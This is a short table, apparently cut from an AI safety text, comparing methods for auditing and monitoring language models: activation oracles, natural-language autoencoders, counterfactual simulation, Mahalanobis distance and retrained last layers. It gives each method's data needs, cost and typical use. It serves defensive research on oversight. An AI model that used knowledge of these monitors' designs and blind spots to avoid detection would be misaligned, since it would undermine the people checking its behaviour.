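| Activation oracle | No | Answers to general training questions | One run of a language model per question | Audits with a specific question |
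| Natural language autoencoder | No | None, but another model writes the first summaries | About 500 written tokens per activation | Audits without a specific question |
| Counterfactual simulation | Yes, or small subspaces | Correct answers and a known mechanism | Several extra runs per answer | Audits of well-understood tasks |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Harmless examples only | Low | Selecting unusual texts for review |
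| Retrained last layers | No | Harmful and harmless examples | Between a probe and a text monitor | Continuous monitoring or the second stage of a cascade |
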